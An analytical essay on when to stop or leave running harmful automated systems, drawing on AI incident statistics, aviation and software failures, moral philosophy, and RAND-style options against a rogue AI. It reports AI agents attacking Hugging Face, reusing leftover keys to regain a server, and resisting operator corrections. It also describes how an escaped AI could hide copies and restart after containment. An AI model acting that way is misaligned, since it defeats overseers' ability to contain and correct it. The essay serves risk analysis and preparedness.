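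## How often waiting was the mistake, counted across many incidents

People noticed problems at Knight Capital and with the 737 MAX well before they acted. But investigators study such cases because they ended badly, so these cases do not show how often people wait too long or how often waiting turns out fine. Researchers have tried to count how often waiting was a mistake across AI incidents, environmental hazards and aircraft landings. None of their figures is a dependable rate, though some come closer than others.

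### 1,213 AI incidents

Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms in which an AI system played a necessary part. It held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400 from a summary and up to eight reports on each incident. They coded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

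In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Something did in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Many harms are over before anyone can react, so the 80 per cent is not the share of incidents in which somebody waited too long. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of testing after the death of Elaine Herzberg as a stop, which seems inconsistent.

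A better measure of inaction is how often people left an available stop unused. By Perez's figures, a stop was available in 580 incidents, and nobody used it in 342 of them, or 59 per cent. Some of those people may have had good reasons, since the coding does not record the downsides of stopping the system.

This measure also rests on the coding that the models found hardest. They agreed on 91 per cent of incidents about whether AI was central, on 80 per cent about what stopped the system, but on only 60 per cent about whether a stop had been possible. Some agreement happens by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

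κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for whether a stop had been possible. The first value implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 per cent agreement, largely because "no stop" is a common answer.

The two models disagreed on whether a stop was available in 273 of the 972 incidents, usually because an operator could have switched the system off but had no legal duty to. Perez settled some of these disagreements himself and others by rules he had fixed beforehand. In the rest he counted the stop as available, which went against his own thesis, so the 59 per cent is probably too high. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

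### Missing authority and missing technology

In 632 incidents a stop was possible in principle but did not exist. Perez asked whether the missing piece was legal authority or technology.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

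His main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of suspending it. Of the 51 physical harms that lacked technology, 24 involved vehicles or robots, and another 18 involved chatbots, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

Authority was missing in 506 of the 632 incidents, or 80 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on how Perez classifies deepfakes and similar content on platforms. His rules treat such content as a legal gap because he thinks the main thing missing is a duty to remove it. He calculates that reversing the rule where it settled a disagreement would lower the share to between 68 and 77 per cent. But the models also applied the rule themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 incidents. Counting all 249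 as technical gaps would lower the share to about 41 per cent. The low figure for physical harm does not depend on the rule.

People stopped 32 per cent of the systems that acted with little supervision, compared with 18 per cent of those that did not act autonomously at all. Perez is cautious about this comparison because the models often gave the same system different autonomy ratings. Only two incidents involved a system resisting a stop: a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into its answers despite its operators' first corrections. The record ends before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it is poor evidence about the newest systems.

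### Old hazards and 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected much older examples of delay in a 2001 report on 14 hazards. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that it asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* adds that contributors had to judge decisions by the standards of the time rather than with hindsight. In the best-known case, asbestos, a British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898, and Britain did not ban the last type in common use until 1999.

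A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), covered hazards such as leaded petrol, mercury and DDT. Its cases show that long delays recur across very different technologies. They can't be used to estimate how often an early warning proves right, because the agency chose them to illustrate how damaging it can be to neglect or misuse precaution.

In 2001 the agency looked for examples of needless precautions and found none it considered strong enough to include. The second volume tried to fill that gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner examined the claim that precaution leads to a great deal of needless regulation. For the underlying study, which they described in 2007, Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues searched the literature for regulations that somebody had called a false alarm, interviewed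 experts, and arrived at 88 cases, mainly from the United States and Europe.

A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk was low. Four cases met this test: the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. Many of the others were judged to be real risks or still unsettled. In some, nobody had regulated the supposed risk, and in others the critics had defined it too narrowly or regulation had replaced one risk with another.

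The 88 cases in the 2013 report are accusations of false alarm, of which the researchers upheld four. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require a count of all precautionary stops, including those that nobody complained about. The study therefore cannot support the conclusion in PreventionWeb's summary that precaution is "nearly always beneficial".

A critical article on the website of Cambridge Network, a British business group, argues that the definition was so narrow that few cases could qualify. It objects that "high confidence" was the researchers' own judgement, and that a scare could not count unless regulators had acted on it. Requiring action is reasonable in a study of needless stops, because a scare that regulators ignored stopped nothing. The complaint about confidence is stronger, because a ban often ends the exposure that would have shown whether a product was dangerous, so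 a needless ban can stay "unsettled" indefinitely. But an unsettled case does not prove that a ban was needless.

### Landings that should have been go-arounds

Airlines have a better source, because flight recorders capture approaches that end normally as well as those that end in accidents. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, put the share of unstable approaches at 3.5 to 4 per cent. Crews go around, abandoning the landing, in only about 3 per cent of these. At the upper estimate, 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches are unstable, and crews go around in about 120 of them and land from the other 3,880. The low rate is not inevitable, since a couple of airlines said their crews follow the go-around rule almost every time.

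The project surveyed 2,340 pilots about their most recent unstable approach or go-around. Pilots who had experienced both were randomly assigned one to describe, which makes it less likely that differences between the groups reflect different kinds of pilot. Those describing a landing rated the risk from the instability at 2.4 out of 6, compared with 4.2 among those describing a go-around. They said their own experience had influenced them most, followed by the crew's competence and coordination, and rated company pressure much lower. Fatigue was about equally common in both groups.

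Blajev and Curtis also report that pilots who landed found their company's rules unrealistic. That may be partly an excuse, because in the randomly chosen groups, pilots who landed and pilots who went around agreed with company policy almost equally. Many crews seem not to have considered a go-around, since only 46 per cent of the pilots who landed recalled discussing one beforehand. Pilots describing a go-around were about four times as likely to remember someone in the cockpit urging one. Pilots who had landed tended to say afterwards that they had made the wrong choice, but they were recalling events from about three years earlier on average and knew the survey was about rule-breaking.

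Going around has its own dangers. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. The researchers also reviewed 64 investigated events from 2000 to 2012 involving a go-around. They rated 18 as high risk, 25 as moderate and 21 as free of risk. The hazards were loss of control, flying into the ground and collision with another aircraft. The researchers did not choose these events at random, so the proportions do not apply to ordinary flights.

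If crews always obeyed the rule to go around when an approach is unstable, they would make up to 3,880 more go-arounds per 100,000 approaches. One in ten of those, or nearly 400, would have a potentially hazardous outcome. Very few would end in an accident, and crews might handle go-arounds better with more practice. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend changing the rules so that crews do not abandon low-risk landings. They suggest that a crew member repeatedly call "unstable" as the aircraft descends, until a fixed point at which the crew must go around if the approach is still unstable.

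They also estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all airline accidents, multiplying the 65 per cent that happen during approach and landing by the 83 per cent of those that a go-around could have avoided. But in one place they describe the 83 per cent as a share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. Excursions are only a third of accidents, so the benefit would then be nearer 27 per cent. Even that would be large, and it suggests that many of the 3,880 landings are mistakes. Nobody can say what share, because the survey did not measure how dangerous each approach was.

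### Three long delays

Another way to measure waiting is to time it. Three well-documented failures of ordinary software lasted much longer than Knight Capital's.

| System | First clear warning | Effective stop | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine | June 1985: a hospital physicist asks the maker whether it can overdose patients | February 1987: American and Canadian regulators tell hospitals, through the maker, to end routine use | 20 months |
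| Robodebt, an Australian welfare-debt scheme | December 2014: government lawyers advise that its method is unlawful | November 2019: the government stops raising debts by that method alone | Almost 5 years |
| Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system | 2000: branch managers report false shortfalls | About 2015: the Post Office ends prosecutions based on it | About 15 years |

The Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who reconstructed the accidents in 1993, report that its Canadian maker told a hospital physicist that an overdose was impossible, then blamed a switch after the next accident. A hospital in Texas reproduced one of the software faults in April 1986, but the machines stayed in use with a temporary workaround while the maker prepared a repair, much as the 737 MAX later stayed in service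 while Boeing prepared one. In January 1987, a different fault caused an overdose that killed another patient.

Robodebt spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest appeared to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, and so seemed to have claimed benefits wrongly while out of work. Officials went ahead despite the early legal advice. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that the method could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using it. It stopped only when a test case reached the Federal Court, and Perez notes that this was before the court set aside the debt in that case.

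Errors in the Horizon software made money appear to be missing from Post Office branches. The Post Office made branch managers repay it and prosecuted many of them, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon evidence. The Post Office told managers who complained that nobody else had the problem. It investigated and prosecuted cases in which it was also the alleged victim, and the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise. Managers could rarely do that without records held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. The prosecutions, the worst consequence of the errors, ended in 2015, but the software stayed in use.

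In all three cases the organisation that received the warnings also ran or sold the system, and could stop it only by admitting a serious mistake. The lengths of the delays are less certain than they look in the table, because they depend on which warning counts as the first. The Robodebt delay was two years and eight months if measured from the tribunal's ruling. People also identify the first warning after learning that it was right. The Post Office also received complaints from managers who had simply made errors, although that does not excuse 15 years without a proper independent check.

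### Averted disasters and needless stops

Accident records mostly cover one of four possible outcomes.

| | Someone stopped the system | Nobody stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| It was dangerous | Often unrecorded, because no disaster followed | Often recorded, because people came to harm |
| It was safe | Seldom recorded, and hard to prove | Seldom recorded, because nothing happened |

A database that records failures more often than successes can badly distort a count. Suppose 1,000 systems become dangerous and people stop 600 of them in time. If the database picks up 5 per cent of those successes and 80 per cent of the 400 failures, it will contain 30 stops and 320 failures. The failure rate calculated from it will be 91 per cent, when the true rate is 40 per cent. Perez accepts that his own finding of 80 per cent is partly due to using a catalogue of things that went wrong. The database includes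 near harms but does not label them consistently, so he could not correct for this.

Even a complete record would leave some cases undecided. edie reports that the European Environment Agency considered the millennium bug as a possible false alarm for later study. Companies spent heavily before 2000 to repair programs that stored years as two digits, and very little then went wrong. The result would have been the same whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was always small.

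The losses from stopping are easier to record. If OpenAI published how many pauses its 30-minute rule led to, how long each lasted and how many of the alarms later proved false, outsiders could estimate the losses from needless pauses. They would still have to guess how much harm the justified pauses had prevented.

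## When leaving a harmful process running is defensible

Whether somebody was right to leave a particular system running depends on their reason, so counting incidents cannot settle the question. Five reasons come up repeatedly. Stopping the system may do more harm than leaving it running, waiting may bring useful information, or the person able to stop it may have no right to. People may also learn to ignore alarms after needless stops, and they may learn from small failures how to prevent large ones. Each reason is sometimes sound but depends on premises that are often false.

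### When the stop does more harm

The first argument assumes that stopping the system would do more harm than leaving it running, and that nobody has a safer way to stop it. At Nantes, shutting down a burning locomotive led to 47 deaths, far worse than losing the locomotive. But setting more hand brakes or starting another engine first would have been a safer way to shut it down. The argument therefore justified leaving the engine on only until the train was secure.

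The case for waiting also depends on stopping becoming safer later. At Chernobyl the emergency shutdown probably triggered the surge that destroyed the reactor, but it is unclear whether the crew could have reached a safer moment by waiting.

Estimates of the danger of a stop are suspect mainly because the people who make them often stand to lose from the stop. An operator can nearly always name some damage that a shutdown would do, and stopping would have forced the UK Post Office to admit that it had prosecuted innocent people. But an estimate can be right even when the operator has a motive to exaggerate, as the Nantes case shows. Outsiders can check the estimate and whether anyone is preparing a safer stop. If nobody is, the operator is refusing to stop the process rather than delaying the stop.

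### Waiting for information

Waiting to find out more makes sense if the answer will come soon, if it could change the decision, and if little irreversible harm will happen first. Knight Capital's staff tried to find out what was wrong with their router, but they had to disconnect it whatever the answer was. The Federal Aviation Administration got useful data within three days of the second 737 MAX crash, but another crash in that time would have been irreversible. British reactor operators can usually wait safely because automatic systems have already acted for them.

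In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the decision whether to develop a natural area to explain why keeping a choice open has a value of its own. A government that leaves a wild valley alone now can still dam it next year, but it cannot restore a valley it has flooded.

For example, a dam might be worth 20, while the valley left wild is worth either 4 or 30, with equal probability. The wild valley is worth 17 on average, so building now looks better. But if the government will learn the valley's value in a year, it can wait and build only if that value is 4. It then ends up with either 20 or 30, an average of 25. Waiting is therefore worth 5 more than building now, minus any loss from the year's delay. Economists call this gain option value.

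Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo. For a runaway system that is usually stopping it, although people sometimes cite option value as a reason to wait. OpenAI could have paused its hacking test in June and resumed it a day later, but nobody can make a stolen secret secret again. Option value favours leaving a system running mainly when stopping it can't be undone, as when it means deleting software from a stranger's computer.

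Option value is only one amount to weigh against others, and a remote chance of irreversible harm adds little to it. If any such chance justified a stop, almost everything would be forbidden, since any flight might end in a crash. Stopping a system can also do permanent harm, for example to a patient whose hospital relies on it. Irreversibility also comes in degrees. Knight's investors could replace lost money, but the deaths of the 737 MAX passengers were permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also distinguish between a catastrophe from which civilisation can recover and one that permanently destroys its ability to recover. The case for stopping early is strongest when the harm could be of the second kind.

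### Harm that grows while people investigate

Suppose an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and engineers need two hours to find out. A needless stop costs $5 million, and a real fault does $1 million of damage an hour. The engineers should wait, because waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 × $2 million, or $1 million, while stopping immediately has an expected cost of 0.5 × $5 million, or $2.5 million. As in the break-even rule, the cost of the stop counts only if the alarm is false, because a real fault would force a stop anyway.

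Now suppose the damage starts at the same rate but doubles every half hour. After t hours the rate is 2^(2t) million dollars an hour, and the total damage over two hours, in millions of dollars, is

∫₀² 2^(2t) dt = (2⁴ − 1) / (2 ln 2) ≈ 10.8.

Half of that is $5.4 million, so the engineers should stop the system at once.

| Time needed to diagnose | Expected cost of waiting, steady harm | Expected cost of waiting, doubling harm |
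|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $0.5 million | $1.1 million |
| 2 hours | $1 million | $5.4 million |
| 3 hours | $1.5 million | $22.7 million |

Stopping costs $2.5 million in every row. Waiting is better if diagnosis takes less than five hours when the harm is steady, or less than about 90 minutes when it keeps doubling.

Engineers who have already waited 90 minutes for a two-hour diagnosis should still stop the process, even if they feel they should finish the diagnosis. The last half hour alone has an expected cost of $2.9 million, and the money already lost is gone whatever they decide.

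Steady and doubling harm are hard to tell apart at first. In the first half hour, a real fault would do $500,000 of damage if the harm were steady and about $720,000 if it were doubling, and few organisations could measure the difference in time. Engineers can still consider what kind of system they are dealing with. Worms can copy themselves and AI agents can recruit one another, so it is sensible to assume that the harm they do will grow. Miscalculated welfare debts do not multiply by themselves, although officials can keep issuing more.

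### Acting without authority

TippingPoint's researchers could have deleted the Kraken bot from strangers' computers in 2008. The argument against doing so was that only the owners or a court could authorize changes to those computers, and neither had. This was true, but it still left TippingPoint free to warn the owners or look for someone with the authority to act. The argument also doesn't apply to anyone who already has that authority, as OpenAI had over its own agents.

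Leaving a harmful process running is hardest to defend in an emergency. Most people would break a car window to free a child on a hot day without first looking for the owner, and would think badly of anyone who didn't. By the same reasoning, a researcher who can stop a program that steals passwords every day should not have to wait for a judge's approval.

But the person breaking the window can see the child and knows that only one window will break. TippingPoint could not see the computers it would have altered, and a mistake could have affected all of them at about the same time. Acting without permission is easiest to defend when the danger is obvious and the rescuer can see what the rescue will break. Otherwise it is usually better to ask a court if the harm is slow enough, as it was with the Coreflood botnet in 2011. If the harm is too fast for that, someone must already have the authority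 to act, as operators in California's refineries do.

### Needless stops and ignored alarms

Uber delayed its test car's emergency braking because the software often detected hazards that did not exist. A more general argument is that people respond less readily to alarms that have often been false, so a needless stop today makes them slower in a real emergency. According to this argument, that slower response causes more harm later than the stop is likely to prevent now.

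There is good reason to believe that people respond less readily to alarms after needless stops. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, staff took the alarms for a familiar drainage problem while a toxic chemical was escaping. But whether the later harm is greater depends on amounts that people rarely estimate. Suppose one more needless stop lowers the chance that staff will respond to the next real alarm from 90 to 89 per cent, and ignoring that alarm would cost $100 million. The loss of trust then has an expected cost of $1 million. Adding this to the $5 million stop in the earlier example raises the expected cost of stopping from $2.5 million to $3 million. The engineers should still wait if the harm is steady and stop if it doubles.

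Leaving a system running can also teach people to ignore alarms. Knight Capital's staff generally did not read the automated emails that might have warned them. A team that lets one alarm pass without consequences will more easily do so again. Automatic stops seem to avoid this problem because they work whether or not anyone trusts them.

But people can switch off an automatic stop that annoys them. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly to reduce erratic behaviour, and China suspended its stock-market circuit breaker after four days. Designers should therefore take this risk seriously when they choose a threshold. It is a much weaker reason for an operator facing a particular alarm to wait. The operator's estimate of whether the alarm is real already reflects its record of mistakes, so treating that record as a separate reason to wait would count it twice.

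### Learning from small failures

Forest managers sometimes let a small fire burn because it uses up fuel that would feed a larger one. The equivalent argument for leaving a harmful automated process running is that a small failure exposes a weakness nobody would otherwise find, that people will fix it, and that the fix will prevent much more harm than the failure causes.

The 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse reactor exposed the misunderstanding about water levels behind the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later. But the manufacturer and the regulator did not give operators clearer instructions, so the smaller failure did not prevent the later accident. After losing $7.5 million to a faulty test in 2011, Knight Capital repaired only the system involved. Unlike a small fire, which removes fuel even if nobody studies it, a software failure leaves the fault in place until somebody repairs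 it.

Learning from a failure probably doesn't require letting it continue, either. The Davis-Besse crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and investigators could have learned much the same if the crew had closed it after two minutes. Stopping a failure early may even preserve better evidence.

Letting a harmful process run can reveal behaviour that takes time to appear. Police may need to watch a botnet for weeks to identify the criminals, and researchers who stopped every AI agent at its first odd action might never have found out that hundreds of them could organise an attack. This is a good reason to let systems fail in a closed simulation, but a poor one when the harm falls on people who never agreed to it, as it did on Hugging Face.

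### Doing harm and allowing it

By leaving Kraken alone, TippingPoint only allowed the criminals to do harm, whereas it would have done harm itself if it had crashed a hospital's computer. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, even when the results are the same. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that if they are wrong, there should be an outcry over the millions of children whom nobody saves from malnutrition and disease.

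The British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. The driver may leave behind one person who needs help, but may not run over someone lying in the road. One person dies and five survive in both cases, but the driver kills someone only in the second. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, compares several attempts to define this difference. In another article, Woollard interprets the best version of Foot's account to mean that a person brings about a harm only if their behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to it.

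Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the distinction between harming people and failing to help them on the basis of rights. Roughly, people's lives and bodies would not really belong to them if others were allowed to harm them whenever doing so produced a better overall outcome. Failing to help someone does not take control of their life in this way, so it is easier to justify.

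James Rachels attacked the distinction in 1975 with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes in to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thought Jones was just as bad as Smith and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Shelly Kagan, in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), argued that nobody had defined the distinction satisfactorily or explained why it should matter.

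Defenders can reply that Jones wanted the child dead and could have saved him with no effort. Those facts make his conduct so bad that they may hide a difference that matters in other cases. This is a fair reply to Rachels, since a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in all. Kagan's challenge is harder to meet. Quinn answers it by appealing to rights, but someone who cares only about results will not accept that answer.

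Even if the distinction matters, it gives little help to anyone who built or runs the harmful system. On Foot's account, launching an AI agent is part of the sequence that leads to any damage the agent does, so its operator is not in the position of a stranger who notices the damage.

Quinn's own theory is stricter still about machines. In his example, a train is running automatically to a rescue, and someone is trapped on the track ahead. The person in charge could brake but lets the train continue because the rescue depends on it. Quinn counts this as harmful action even though the person does nothing, because they want the train to keep moving and its movement kills the trapped person. An operator who leaves a dangerous test running to get its results is in much the same position, but one who leaves it running because the off switch would hurt someone is not. This objection therefore does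 not affect the first of the five arguments.

A builder might argue that the launch was careful and blameless, so leaving the system running is only a failure to rescue. Philosophers disagree about such cases. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report a dilemma raised by Hanna in 2014 about people who allow themselves to have done harm, such as a poisoner who could still supply the antidote but doesn't. Explanations of why this is worse than merely allowing harm seem to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, while explanations of why it is less bad than doing harm seem to reduce it to merely allowing harm.

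Whether leaving a system on is as bad as attacking its victims matters when stopping it would hurt someone else. If it is as bad, the system's builder may have to accept more harm to bystanders to stop it than a stranger would. When stopping the system is easy and safe, the question doesn't need to be settled, because even a blameless builder or a passer-by would have a strong duty to press the button. The people at Davis station, for example, had a duty to stop the escalator even though none of them had built it.

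Switching a system off can also be a way of doing harm. Jeff McMahan, whose account Woollard discusses, thought that when people remove a barrier holding back a threat, it matters whether they provided the barrier themselves. At Nantes, the railway's engine was holding back the train, and the firefighters removed that barrier when they shut the engine off, though they did so innocently and on the railway's instructions.

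### An AI outside anyone's control

An AI system that had escaped everyone's control and copied itself around the world would be the most serious test of the claim that stopping a process may be worse than letting it run. This has not happened. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

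In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone. He assumed that the rogue AI was spreading worldwide and posed a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat.

One measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The resulting electromagnetic pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, so large data centres might survive while the power grid failed. An AI with its own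 backup power could then be better off than the people fighting it. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The most practical target is the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. If all 13 servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored records expired. But an AI could keep its own list of addresses. Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough, but there are over 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important cables might disrupt most traffic, but it would not isolate every copy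 of the AI. Hospitals, banks and power companies would lose services they depend on, and people would have to hunt for the AI without the internet.

The third is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. These would destroy much less than a nuclear explosion, but nobody has built them. The Welchia worm of 2003 is a discouraging precedent because it overloaded networks while deleting another worm. A hunter/killer AI might also need so much independence to win that it escaped control too.

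Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that countries need to plan together before a crisis, and that the lack of a good remedy makes prevention more important.

These doubts about effectiveness matter as much as the damage. A global shutdown does enormous harm even when the alarm is real, so its cost counts in every case. If the alarm has a probability p of being real, the shutdown has a probability q of working, the AI would do harm L and the shutdown would do harm C, the shutdown is worthwhile only when

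p × q × L > C.

If a shutdown would do a twentieth as much harm as the AI and has one chance in four of working, it is worth ordering only when the alarm is more than 20 per cent likely to be real. At that level of harm, a shutdown with less than one chance in 20 of working is not worth ordering even when the alarm is certain to be real.

Even when everybody's life is at stake, not every chance to stop an AI is worth taking. A failed attempt could leave people without the power and communications they need for a second attempt, and a nuclear exchange could itself end civilisation. In such a case it can be right to leave the AI running for the moment and use narrower measures, such as cutting power to the data centres where it is known to be.

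Governments would also have to decide when to act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants playing senior American officials assessed the national security implications of a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and recommended a response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and that containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone detects it.

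Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose six warning levels, from 0 to 5. At level 3, several systems in ordinary use show the same worrying behaviour. At level 4, such incidents are widespread and do measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, so a government that wanted a usable trigger would have to act before then.

### Containing an AI without destroying it

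Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that people can begin to recover from a rogue AI once they have contained it, even if they have not destroyed it. Containing it means taking away the computers, networks, power, factories or robots it needs to act freely. A copy may survive but be able to do little. This gives people more ways to stop an AI, because containment may require much less destruction than finding and deleting every copy.

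Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. The mildest affect no more than one data centre, the next restrict networks and many data centres, and the most drastic shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity. He thinks the threshold for each class should roughly match the damage its measures would do. He would generally not let an automatic trigger order the most drastic measures, because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

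Matching the threshold to the damage is sensible if officials compare the damage a shutdown would cause with the harm the system would still do. Gruetzemacher's wording suggests comparing the shutdown's damage with the harm already done, but then the shutdown would come too late for a system whose harm keeps doubling. By the time such a system had done as much damage as a shutdown would, it would do at least as much again in the next doubling period.

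Gruetzemacher warns that containment also has to last until the threat is gone, or everyone will be back where they started. An AI could hide pieces of itself on many home computers, along with a small program that reads the news and restarts the AI once the restrictions end. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something simpler and used leftover keys to get back into a server.

The surest remedy he offers is to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. But he expects that days without digital infrastructure could cause severe shortages, so officials would be under great pressure to reconnect before they were sure it was safe, especially if the AI stayed quiet.

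Containment is therefore enough to begin recovery if people can verify where the AI is and can live with the restrictions while they search for the rest of it. It would probably be enough for an AI confined to a few data centres whose customers can move elsewhere, but the case for it is much weaker if the AI is scattered across millions of home computers. Gruetzemacher wants governments to store food and medicine and strengthen power supplies beforehand, which would make a long containment easier to bear and also help in other disasters.

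### The cases compared

The table below applies these arguments to the main cases. The last column is a judgement on what people could have known at the time, and some of the other entries are rough. For example, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days, but the attack on Hugging Face itself took less than three.

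| Case | Speed of harm | Could the harm be undone? | Danger of the stop | Who had authority | Was leaving it running defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator at Davis station | Minutes | No | Very low | Anyone | No |
| Burning locomotive at Nantes | Minutes to hours | Yes, if only the locomotive burned | Very high | Firefighters, on the railway's instructions | Yes, until someone had secured the train |
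| Knight Capital's router | Millions of dollars a minute | Only by replacing the money | Low | Knight, with no clear rule about who decided | No |
| Chernobyl reactor | Seconds, once the surge began | No | Very high | The operators | Unclear, as there may have been no safe choice |
| Uber's test car | About a second | No | Moderate, from cars behind | The software and the operator | No |
| 737 MAX after the first crash | Months | No | Low, but expensive | The Federal Aviation Administration | No, without better evidence that pilots could cope |
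| Kraken botnet | Months | Partly | Uncertain, probably low | Owners and courts, not TippingPoint | Yes for TippingPoint, while it looked for someone with authority |
| OpenAI's agents after the June alert | Days | Partly | Low | OpenAI | No |
| Fable 5 | No known harm | Does not apply | Moderate, from lost services | The Commerce Department, on an unpublished legal basis | Probably, on the published evidence |
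| An AI outside anyone's control | Unknown, possibly growing | Possibly not | Low for one data centre, catastrophic for a global shutdown | Unsettled | Only when every available stop would probably do more harm than good |
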